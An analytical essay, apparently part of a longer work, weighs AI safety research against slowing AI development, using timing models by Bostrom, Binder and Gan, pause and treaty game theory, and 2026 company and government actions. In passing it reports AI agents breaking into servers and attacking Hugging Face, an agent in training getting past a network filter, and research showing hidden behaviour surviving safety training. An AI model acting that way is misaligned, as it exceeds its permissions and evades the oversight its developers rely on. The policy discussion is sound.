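Effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, compared the two cases in an online discussion. One writer wanted to delay research on solar geoengineering. He thought governments were unlikely to use it until warming reached about 4°C, several decades from now, while talk of it could weaken emission cuts today. A critic replied that advanced AI also seemed some way off, so the same reasoning would rule out AI safety research, which might lead people to play down the danger or even speed up a technology that nobody could control.

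The writer accepted that if the cases were alike, he would want to delay AI safety research too. But he thought they differed in two ways. First, some people saw a real chance of advanced AI within twenty years, and the philosopher Toby Ord's median estimate was about twenty years. Second, the writer thought AI safety research had minimal downsides, since he had never heard anyone give them as a reason not to do it. In climate research, by contrast, there was almost a taboo on speaking well of solar geoengineering.

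His point about timing is sound. If people need a fix in 50 years and can develop it in 15, they can wait 35 years before starting. If they may need it in 20 years and have no idea how long it will take, they should start at once. The case is stronger now than when he made it, since AI agents have already broken into a real company's servers. Urgency makes delaying the research harmful, but the research could still cause complacency, and a shorter deadline leaves less time to correct it.

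The argument from what people say is much weaker. A harm can be real before anyone complains of it, and critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback now do complain of this one. The taboo among climate researchers shows that they fear mitigation deterrence, but the policymakers in Andrews, Delton and Kline's study were wrong to fear it. So the taboo on geoengineering research and the earlier silence about AI safety research don't show whether either is harmful.

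Another writer on the forum goes further and sets the objection aside entirely for geoengineering. He argues that nearly every environmental policy takes some pressure off the others, so the effect is bad but not bad enough to justify delay. This implies that $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, where a fix loses some of its benefit but still helps. He may well be right about a technology that works, but if the technology never arrives, even a small loss of restraint makes things worse.

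The writer who wanted to delay geoengineering research could have given a better reason for treating the two cases differently. Governments have promised to cut emissions, and a distant remedy could weaken those promises. They have imposed few limits on the pace of AI development, so alignment research has less restraint to undermine. Its more serious side effect is that it improves products, which geoengineering research does not, though this applies mainly to work that makes models more useful. Research that exposes faults, such as Hubinger and colleagues' demonstration that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, gives a company little to sell and may alarm people, as aerosol injection seems to have alarmed participants in Merk et al.'s experiment.

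## Does a solvable problem call for research or for restraint?

A fix can only weaken restraint that somebody wants in the first place. If researchers could remove the hazard from AI altogether, slowing development might look like a waste. The contrast with carbon dioxide suggests an argument for saying so:

1. Better design could bring the danger from each AI system close to zero.
2. Research can therefore end the hazard, while restraint can only shrink it or put it off.
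3. Restraint costs people the benefits of AI for as long as it lasts, while a solution lets them keep those benefits.
4. Researchers can find the solution before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe.
5. So people should put their effort into research and leave the pace of development alone.

The claim about design is open, since nobody knows how to align a system cleverer than people and nobody has proved it impossible. The claim about benefits fits the ozone case, where people kept their refrigerators after the harmful refrigerants were phased out. But the conclusion depends on the claim about timing, which does not follow from the others. A problem that takes thirty years to solve is solvable, but the solution comes too late if a company builds the dangerous system in five. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he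 still wants governments to ban advanced AI.

People can also accept that AI is a removable hazard and draw the opposite conclusion:

1. Research takes time.
2. The danger arrives when developers build a capable enough system, whether or not the research is ready.
3. Slower development gives researchers more time before then.
4. The faster research lowers the danger, the more each extra month is worth.
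5. So solvability is a reason to delay.

If research reduces a risk quickly, a short delay is very valuable, but extending it adds little. Suppose that a system would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if a company launched it today. If research cuts the remaining risk by 1 per cent a year, a year's delay removes 0.2 percentage points. At 50 per cent a year, the delay removes 10 points, and at 90 per cent it removes 18. But a second year at 90 per cent removes only 1.8 points, because only 2 points of risk remain after the first.

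Restraint also works differently on the two hazards. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions prevents the harm it would have done, whatever researchers achieve in the meantime, but delaying a dangerous AI system by a year does little lasting good unless somebody uses the year to make it safer.

Neither argument includes what people lose by waiting. The economists who debated in the 1990s whether to cut emissions early or late measured that loss in money. For AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to measure it in years of life.

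### How long is it worth waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an aligned superintelligent system could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette. A patient with such a condition may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but may also die while waiting.

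In the model, people now have 40 years left on average, so their yearly death rate is $m_0 = 1/40$. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is $m_1 = 1/1400$, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everybody. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average whenever

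$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40,$$

where $p$ is the chance of failure. That holds for any $p$ below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers $p$ at a continuous rate $k$. Waiting cuts the risk by $kp$ a year, which is worth $kp/m_1$ years of expected life. People also live through the year itself, which adds 1. On the other side, a fraction $m_0$ of them die during the year and lose their chance of a very long life, which costs $m_0(1-p)/m_1$. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

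$$\frac{kp}{m_1} + 1 = \frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}.$$

Multiplying by $m_1$ and solving for $p$ gives the risk at which people should launch:

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{k + m_0}.$$

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, which makes $k$ about 0.105. Waiting another year then adds about 75 years of expected life and takes away 17.5, so people should wait. Once the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years.

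A risk that starts at $p_0$ reaches $p^*$ after $\ln(p_0/p^*)/k$ years. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, this formula reproduces the waits in Bostrom's tables, which are easiest to read in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online for comment:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting ends (no discounting) | Best wait (no discounting) | Best wait (3% discounting) |
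|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | Launch at once | 142 years |
| 1% | 69% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the best wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, too many people die during the wait for too little extra safety. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, research removes most of it within two years, so a longer wait adds little. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.5 per cent a year.

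The last column, which discounts later years of life at 3 per cent a year, shows a different pattern. Discounting makes a 1,400-year life much less valuable and adds 0.03 to the denominator of the formula. If research achieved nothing, people who did not discount would still accept a risk of up to 97 per cent, but those who discounted at this rate would accept only 44 per cent. They would therefore never launch from a starting risk of 50 per cent without progress, and the slower the progress, the longer they would wait. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait is again longest at intermediate rates of progress. They would launch at once if the risk fell by 1 per cent a year, and wait 2.6 years at either 10 or 50 per cent and 1.3 years at 90 per cent.

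So Bostrom's result about middling solvability holds only if people would accept the starting risk even if research were useless. Someone who finds a 50 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable on any terms will find instead that harder problems call for longer delays.

The size of the benefit matters as much as the discount rate. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the formula would give a wait of 19.5 years instead of 9.4 at 10 per cent progress. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to $m_1$ without superintelligence, $p^*$ would be zero, and people would gain by waiting for as long as research was still lowering the risk. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait. When he assumes that life after a launch is twice as good as life now, the wait shortens from 11.3 to 6.7 years at 3 per cent discounting and 10 per cent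 progress.

### Whose lives count?

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, so in his model human extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people it kills. In the comments beneath the online version, he says he would not argue that this view is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

An earlier model, which Binder published in 2021, leaves out individual deaths and asks only whether humanity survives. Bostrom summarises its condition: launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance $\lambda$ that something other than AI ends humanity. The chance of surviving $t$ years and then launching successfully is $e^{-\lambda t}(1-p)$. Waiting raises it as long as the chance of success grows faster than $\lambda$, so waiting ends when

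$$\frac{kp}{1-p} = \lambda, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p^* = \frac{\lambda}{k+\lambda}.$$

This is Bostrom's formula with $\lambda$ in place of the ordinary death rate and nothing subtracted. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 per cent a year and research cuts the AI risk by 10 per cent a year. People should then launch when the risk is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in Bostrom's model. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, they would wait about 38 years instead of 9.4.

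The delay is still longest when the problem is moderately solvable, but the rate of progress that counts as moderate is now much lower. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the wait in either model is longest when research lowers the AI risk roughly three times as fast as the background danger kills people. In Bostrom's model, that means research lowers the risk by a little under 8 per cent a year. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 per cent, the figure is about 0.3 per cent a year, and the wait is more than two centuries.

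Most people probably hold a view somewhere between these. One reader of the online version recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. In Bostrom's model, a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies waiting 8 months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth leaves them 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6. The same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table. A modest concern for later generations therefore removes much of the urgency, at least if the calculation is right about how long people would live.

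Other readers criticized the choice itself. Jan Kulveit argued that the calculation ignores what living people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. Another critic pointed out that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and would probably have gone extinct. I think this is the best objection, because it does not rely on any particular theory of what future people are worth.

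Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on living citizens than on distant generations, so his assumption is closer to actual politics than the opposite extreme. Budgets do favor living citizens, but the critic noted that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive were sure of happy lives.

The best launch date also differs among living people. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait before launch is about four months for somebody with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for somebody with 60. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick have the least time to wait.

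Research in general raises a similar problem. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is good if it also helps terrorists to engineer viruses. The deaths forecast from attacks that don't end civilisation are too few to outweigh the benefits, so the answer depends on the chance that civilisation ends. In one version of his model, speeding up science would not be worthwhile if the forecasts of biosecurity and other specialists were right and humanity's future were worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Skilled general forecasters put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times lower, and by their figures the future would have to be worth vastly more to change the answer. Clancy leans towards the lower forecasts. People therefore disagree about both the value of the future and the size of the danger in biology, as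 they do in AI.

### Promising both safety and speed

In Bostrom's analysis, the best length of wait depends on how fast research lowers the risk. Nobody has measured that rate, so a regulator would have to choose a policy without knowing it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what such a regulator could safely promise.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two promises, a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a deadline for each stage of development. Under the deadline, no stage may arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.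 At full speed this takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30.

Without safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. If the company put all its computing power into safety, research would lower the danger at a continuous rate of 0.236 a month, halving it every 2.9 months. Gan calls this the fitted productivity. If actual productivity is $a$ times as high, the work takes at least

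$$\frac{\ln 57}{0.236\,a} \approx \frac{17.2}{a} \text{ months}.$$

That fits into 30 months only if $a$ is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. If $a$ is lower, researchers cannot produce the necessary knowledge in time, whatever order they work in, so the regulator cannot keep both promises and has to allow more risk or more delay.

The minimum is optimistic, since a company that puts everything into safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could carry out. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, twelve months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to that path, and can use the rest for safety.

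This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent. At full speed, the chance is 75 per cent even at the fitted productivity, and it would be higher at 0.69. The company's customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of the AI services they would have used over five years.

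All of these figures rest on forecasters' judgments. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year's lead over a rival. It also judged that strict outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the 75 per cent to about 40. Gan treats that as equivalent to a twelve-month pause and calculates from it that one month of safety research at the company's usual level of effort removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. That is about 64 per cent a year, which is faster than most of the rates in Bostrom's table. Gan presents the numbers as implications of the forecasters' example, not as estimates.

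Others put the risk far lower, with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. Gan finds that the required productivity is the same whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 per cent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, both promises would be easier to fulfil.

The most important difference from Bostrom's model appears when research is weak. Under a fixed ceiling on risk, the time needed is inversely proportional to research productivity. It is at least 34 months at half the fitted productivity and more than 14 years at a tenth of it. In Bostrom's undiscounted table, the best choice when research is very slow is to launch at once, because lives are lost during the wait and the risk falls only a little. Whether a hard problem calls for more restraint or none therefore depends on whether there is a level of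 risk that people refuse to accept, however much harm the wait does.

Safety research can reduce the risk even without any delay to development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan uses the same scenario to model a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. Using most of that computing power early cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety, cuts it to 15 per cent in the main model. The two policies burden customers to different degrees, so these figures alone don't show which is better. They do suggest that when research needs time, extra money and computing power can make up for only some of that time.

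### Do safety researchers need the newest models?

People who oppose an early pause often argue that alignment research depends on frontier models, the most capable ones that exist. Weaker models may not show the faults that matter, and they are less useful as research assistants. If they are right, a pause would hold back the research that was the reason for pausing.

Bostrom builds this claim into a more elaborate version of his model. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until the first fully capable system exists. Researchers can then study the system itself, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next year, before progress slows again. Those 1.3 years cut the risk by nearly half, as much as almost 13 years of work beforehand. In this scenario, the best strategy is to build the system quickly and pause once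 it exists, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 50 per cent and the system would normally take five years to build, this means skipping as much of the five years as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years.

He gives reasons for expecting this burst of progress but no measurements, and the evidence from present models is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because studies of earlier models gave little warning of it. Gan also reports Amodei's view that safety researchers achieve much more with present models than they could a few years ago. On the other hand, the training methods that Anthropic's agents developed on small open models mostly carried over to larger ones, and Qi and colleagues discovered how shallow safety training can be by studying open models.

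A pause also leaves researchers with every existing model, so they lose only the ones developers would have built during it. A halt in 2020 would have deprived them of models that write out long, monitorable chains of reasoning, because none existed then. Today researchers have such models and still can't say what separates the ability to imitate a liar from an inclination to lie. They would have plenty to study during a halt, even if some of the answers applied only to present systems.

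In Gan's model, the company can take a twelve-month pause at different points in the 18 months, moving its capability researchers' computing power to safety. Under the main assumptions, the best time to start is immediately. That remains true even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, because early knowledge protects every model that follows. The best date moves substantially only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from the earliest models no longer applies to the last ones. The best date is then a little after month 9, which lowers the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

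Waiting for better models therefore gains about three percentage points, even under assumptions that favour it. Waiting too long loses far more. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Under the main assumptions, a pause that begins after month 16.7 makes things worse, because by then a dangerous model is already running and little danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. A regulator who is unsure of the right month should choose an earlier one. This result can't be used to decide whether to pause today, because the analysis starts with an AI that already automates all software engineering.

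Every plan of this kind assumes that people can stop one sort of research and continue another. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that no one can separate them for long. Von Neumann thought such a separation would probably break down within a decade. In Gan's scenario it would need to last only a few years, since the whole period takes 30 months even with the delay. A decade would roughly cover most of the waits in Bostrom's table, but not those of 29 and 142 years. If safety research also makes models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, a pause on capability research alone would let some capability gains through from the start.

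### Does a likely fix answer the worst case?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that, for climate change, extreme outcomes may matter more than the averages used in much of the argument so far. The IPCC's very likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ends at 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more. Weitzman reasoned that scientists have too little data to estimate the chance of extreme warming precisely, so the probability distribution should have a fat tail, in which the probability of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse. If the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks, the least likely outcomes account for most of the expected loss, and the case for cutting emissions depends on them more than on the best estimate.

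A promising fix seems to weaken this case, but it does so less than one might think. Suppose that, without a fix, the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = x^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a fatter tail, and if $\alpha$ is 1 or less the average loss is infinite. Now suppose that engineers have a fix which fails with probability $p$ and otherwise prevents all loss. The chance becomes

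$$P(L > x) = p\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

A fix that fails with probability $p$ multiplies the chance of a loss above any level $x$ by $p$, so a loss above $2x$ is still $2^{-\alpha}$ times as likely as a loss above $x$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the fix works nine times in ten, the chance of a loss above 100 falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the average loss is still infinite. If $\alpha$ is 2, the same fix cuts the average loss from 2 to 0.2. A likely fix is therefore well worth having when the average loss is finite, but it does not answer Weitzman's argument when the average is infinite.

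Emission cuts also leave the shape of the tail unchanged. Holding carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million instead of 1,120 means one doubling from the pre-industrial level instead of two, which halves the eventual warming whatever the climate sensitivity is. If the tail of warming has an $\alpha$ of 3, any given extreme temperature becomes one eighth as likely. An infinite expected loss would justify unlimited spending on any measure that shrank the tail, so it doesn't help in choosing between research and restraint.

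William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions about how people value extreme losses. Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit, and argued that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets it. With a limit, the effects of the measures multiply. If a fix fails one time in ten and emission cuts make an extreme outcome one eighth as likely, the two together make it one eightieth as likely.

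That multiplication is valid only if the fix is no more likely to fail when the situation is worse, which is doubtful. If the climate is very sensitive, solar geoengineering would have to offset more warming, and a termination shock would be larger. An alignment method is probably most likely to fail on the most capable systems, which could do the most damage. Suppose a fix fails in 10 per cent of ordinary cases but in half of the worst ones. It then only halves the chance of the worst outcomes, which become a larger share of the remaining danger. Emission cuts do not have this weakness, because they prevent more warming when the climate is more sensitive.

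For AI, the worst outcome that most people discuss is the death of everyone, so the possible loss is limited unless one places unlimited value on future generations. Many estimates of its probability fall between 5 and 75 per cent. An imperfect fix is therefore simpler to assess. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and research has a 90 per cent chance of removing the fault, a 2 per cent risk remains. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, people should launch at that point unless further research is cutting the risk by more than about 70 per cent a year. In Binder's model, with the 0.1 per cent background risk assumed earlier, they should keep waiting as long as research is cutting the risk by more than about 5 per cent a year.

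## Which mixtures of research and restraint are proposed for AI?

In Bostrom's and Binder's models, a single planner can choose the launch date. In practice, several companies and at least two governments are competing, so anyone who proposes waiting also has to explain what would stop the others from going ahead.

### Slowing down for a year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gives is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He thinks it has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents, no worse in its aims than the attackers but more skilled, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

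Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Transformer, but he thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for alignment research, which weakens the argument that researchers must wait for better ones.

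In November Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks a safe version is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so his answer would show how much his other two reasons matter to him.

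The November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable.

### Many years, or a halt

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, thinks Amodei is asking for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, does not believe people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

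Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Axios' *First look* describes the plan the group published in July, under which countries would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would reveal everything except their models' parameters, so that outsiders could check their work.

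The group also estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. Its forecasts are very wide, but in the median forecast, if companies applied a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. Amodei hopes for at least a year, more than twice even the longer of these delays, though he would also pace development in other ways.

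Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect developers to get no second attempt, want governments to halt all work towards superintelligence. In November 2025 researchers at their institute drafted a treaty to do this. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing safe applications. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty. Lifland cites it as one of the deals worth negotiating. His group and the institute therefore agree that people should not build the most dangerous systems until they know how to make them safe.

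### Carrying on

President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States would not slow down, according to the Associated Press. He had earlier said that the only safeguard AI needs is a strong and smart president. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole does not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

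Zuckerberg's example supports a real alternative, in which each company holds back a model when it finds a fault. But delaying a model's release cannot prevent harm that the model causes before then, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A company that waits alone also falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to decide that a fault is minor.

### How much does effort lower the risk?

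The 7 per cent risk that Ryan Greenblatt considers achievable assumes a great deal of political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations with progressively less political will:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
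| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are his own judgements, and we cannot tell from them how much of the fall comes from research and how much from restraint, because both increase from Plan E to Plan A. He still recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on companies' staff and leaders.

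A company's or country's lead limits what it can do alone. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A few months is about enough for Plan C. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover at most the shortest version of Plan B, unless the United States also slowed China down.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

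In February Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and tied any pause to its lead over competitors. Anthropic later pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post sceptical of the company.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September an agent in training got past a network filter, and the company said it would stop all other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. It then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The series continued after the pause, as the programmer Simon Willison has since been using GPT-6.2 Astra.

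Also in September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's parameters, and was not reacting to an incident. A commenter there says Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capability work to safety. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days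 after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models.

The 14-day wait probably matters more than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

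Outsiders cannot confirm that either measure happened as described. The blog Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. In October, the company mentioned the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the blog's writer believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual, so customers would hardly have noticed the delay.

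Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They are outside specialists who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this in September, OpenAI followed, and Anthropic has begun working with its evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can't see research plans would struggle to confirm that a company had postponed a training run.

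### How long can one country hold back?

A country that stops can stay ahead only until its rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries. The rival makes progress through its own research, at a speed $a$, and by copying the leader, which closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, the rival catches up after

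$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right) \text{ months}.$$

Copying slows as the gap closes, because the rival has less left to copy. If copying supplies four fifths of the rival's progress at first ($\delta G_0/a = 4$), the rival takes about twice its initial lag to catch up, so a six-month lead lasts about twelve months.

The AI Futures Project judged that a rival six months behind would need about twelve months to catch up. Gan worked backwards from that judgement to estimate that 81 per cent of the rival's initial progress comes from copying, a share nobody has measured. If the judgement is right, the United States could gain about a year by pausing alone, which is the lower end of what Amodei wants and far short of the many years Lifland wants. Halving the rate of copying would add about three months, and halving the growth of the rival's research capacity would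 add a little over one month.

Slowing down alone could also make the world less safe. Gan simulates a rule, much like Amodei's waiting period, that requires researchers to use a model from some months earlier. If rivals are ignored, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. If a rival is racing at full speed, the rule raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 87 per cent, because the delay comes late, when models are most dangerous, and the rival can catch up. Limiting capability research to 5 per cent of computing power and giving 25 per cent to safety lowers the chance to 41 per cent.

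These comparisons assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race and 97 per cent with the waiting rule, so the rule lowers the risk only slightly instead of raising it.

### How long could a joint pause last?

If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither falls behind. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the chance is 79 per cent.

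Each country could still cheat. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can advance. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover cheating in time for a response.

Gan gives each outcome a value to show when the agreement would fail. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of catching it is $c$, cheating does not pay when

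$$3.2\,(1-c) + 1.0\,c \le 2.5,$$

which means that $c$ must be at least 32 per cent. As the time for catching a cheater shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep $c$ that high, and this costs money. At the start, monitoring costs each country about 0.9, which leaves 1.6 of the 2.5. After two years it costs 1.8 and leaves only 0.7, so both countries would do better by racing. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9.

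| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the period modelled) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader and does not need to copy | Never starts |

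The dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values he places on survival and control. He also assumed that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive and that computing power doubles every six months. The rival's lag and the 75 per cent risk at full speed come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. When Gan replaces the risks chosen for the game with the much higher ones from his simulation, a pause holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheater win than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

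The more reliable result is that a pause becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause is about three times as long as the one in Gan's main example. Since growth in computing power makes enforcement harder, a treaty that limited new chips as well as tracking existing ones should last longer.

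### What would a treaty count?

Restraint is the main remedy for climate change, and nearly every country has pledged under the Paris Agreement to limit its emissions. Governments can count coal, oil and gas when companies mine, ship or sell them, then calculate the emissions, because every 12 tonnes of carbon in the fuel produce 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns completely. A country that cheats adds some warming but does not gain a permanent lead, so other countries can discover the extra emissions a few years later and still respond. Replacing coal power stations also makes it harder to go back to coal, whereas a pause in AI development leaves both sides with more and more of the equipment they need to break it.

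Inspectors could count chips and data centres too, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants to measure the models themselves. He wrote in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next fragment of each word a probability $p_i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ fragments is

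$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

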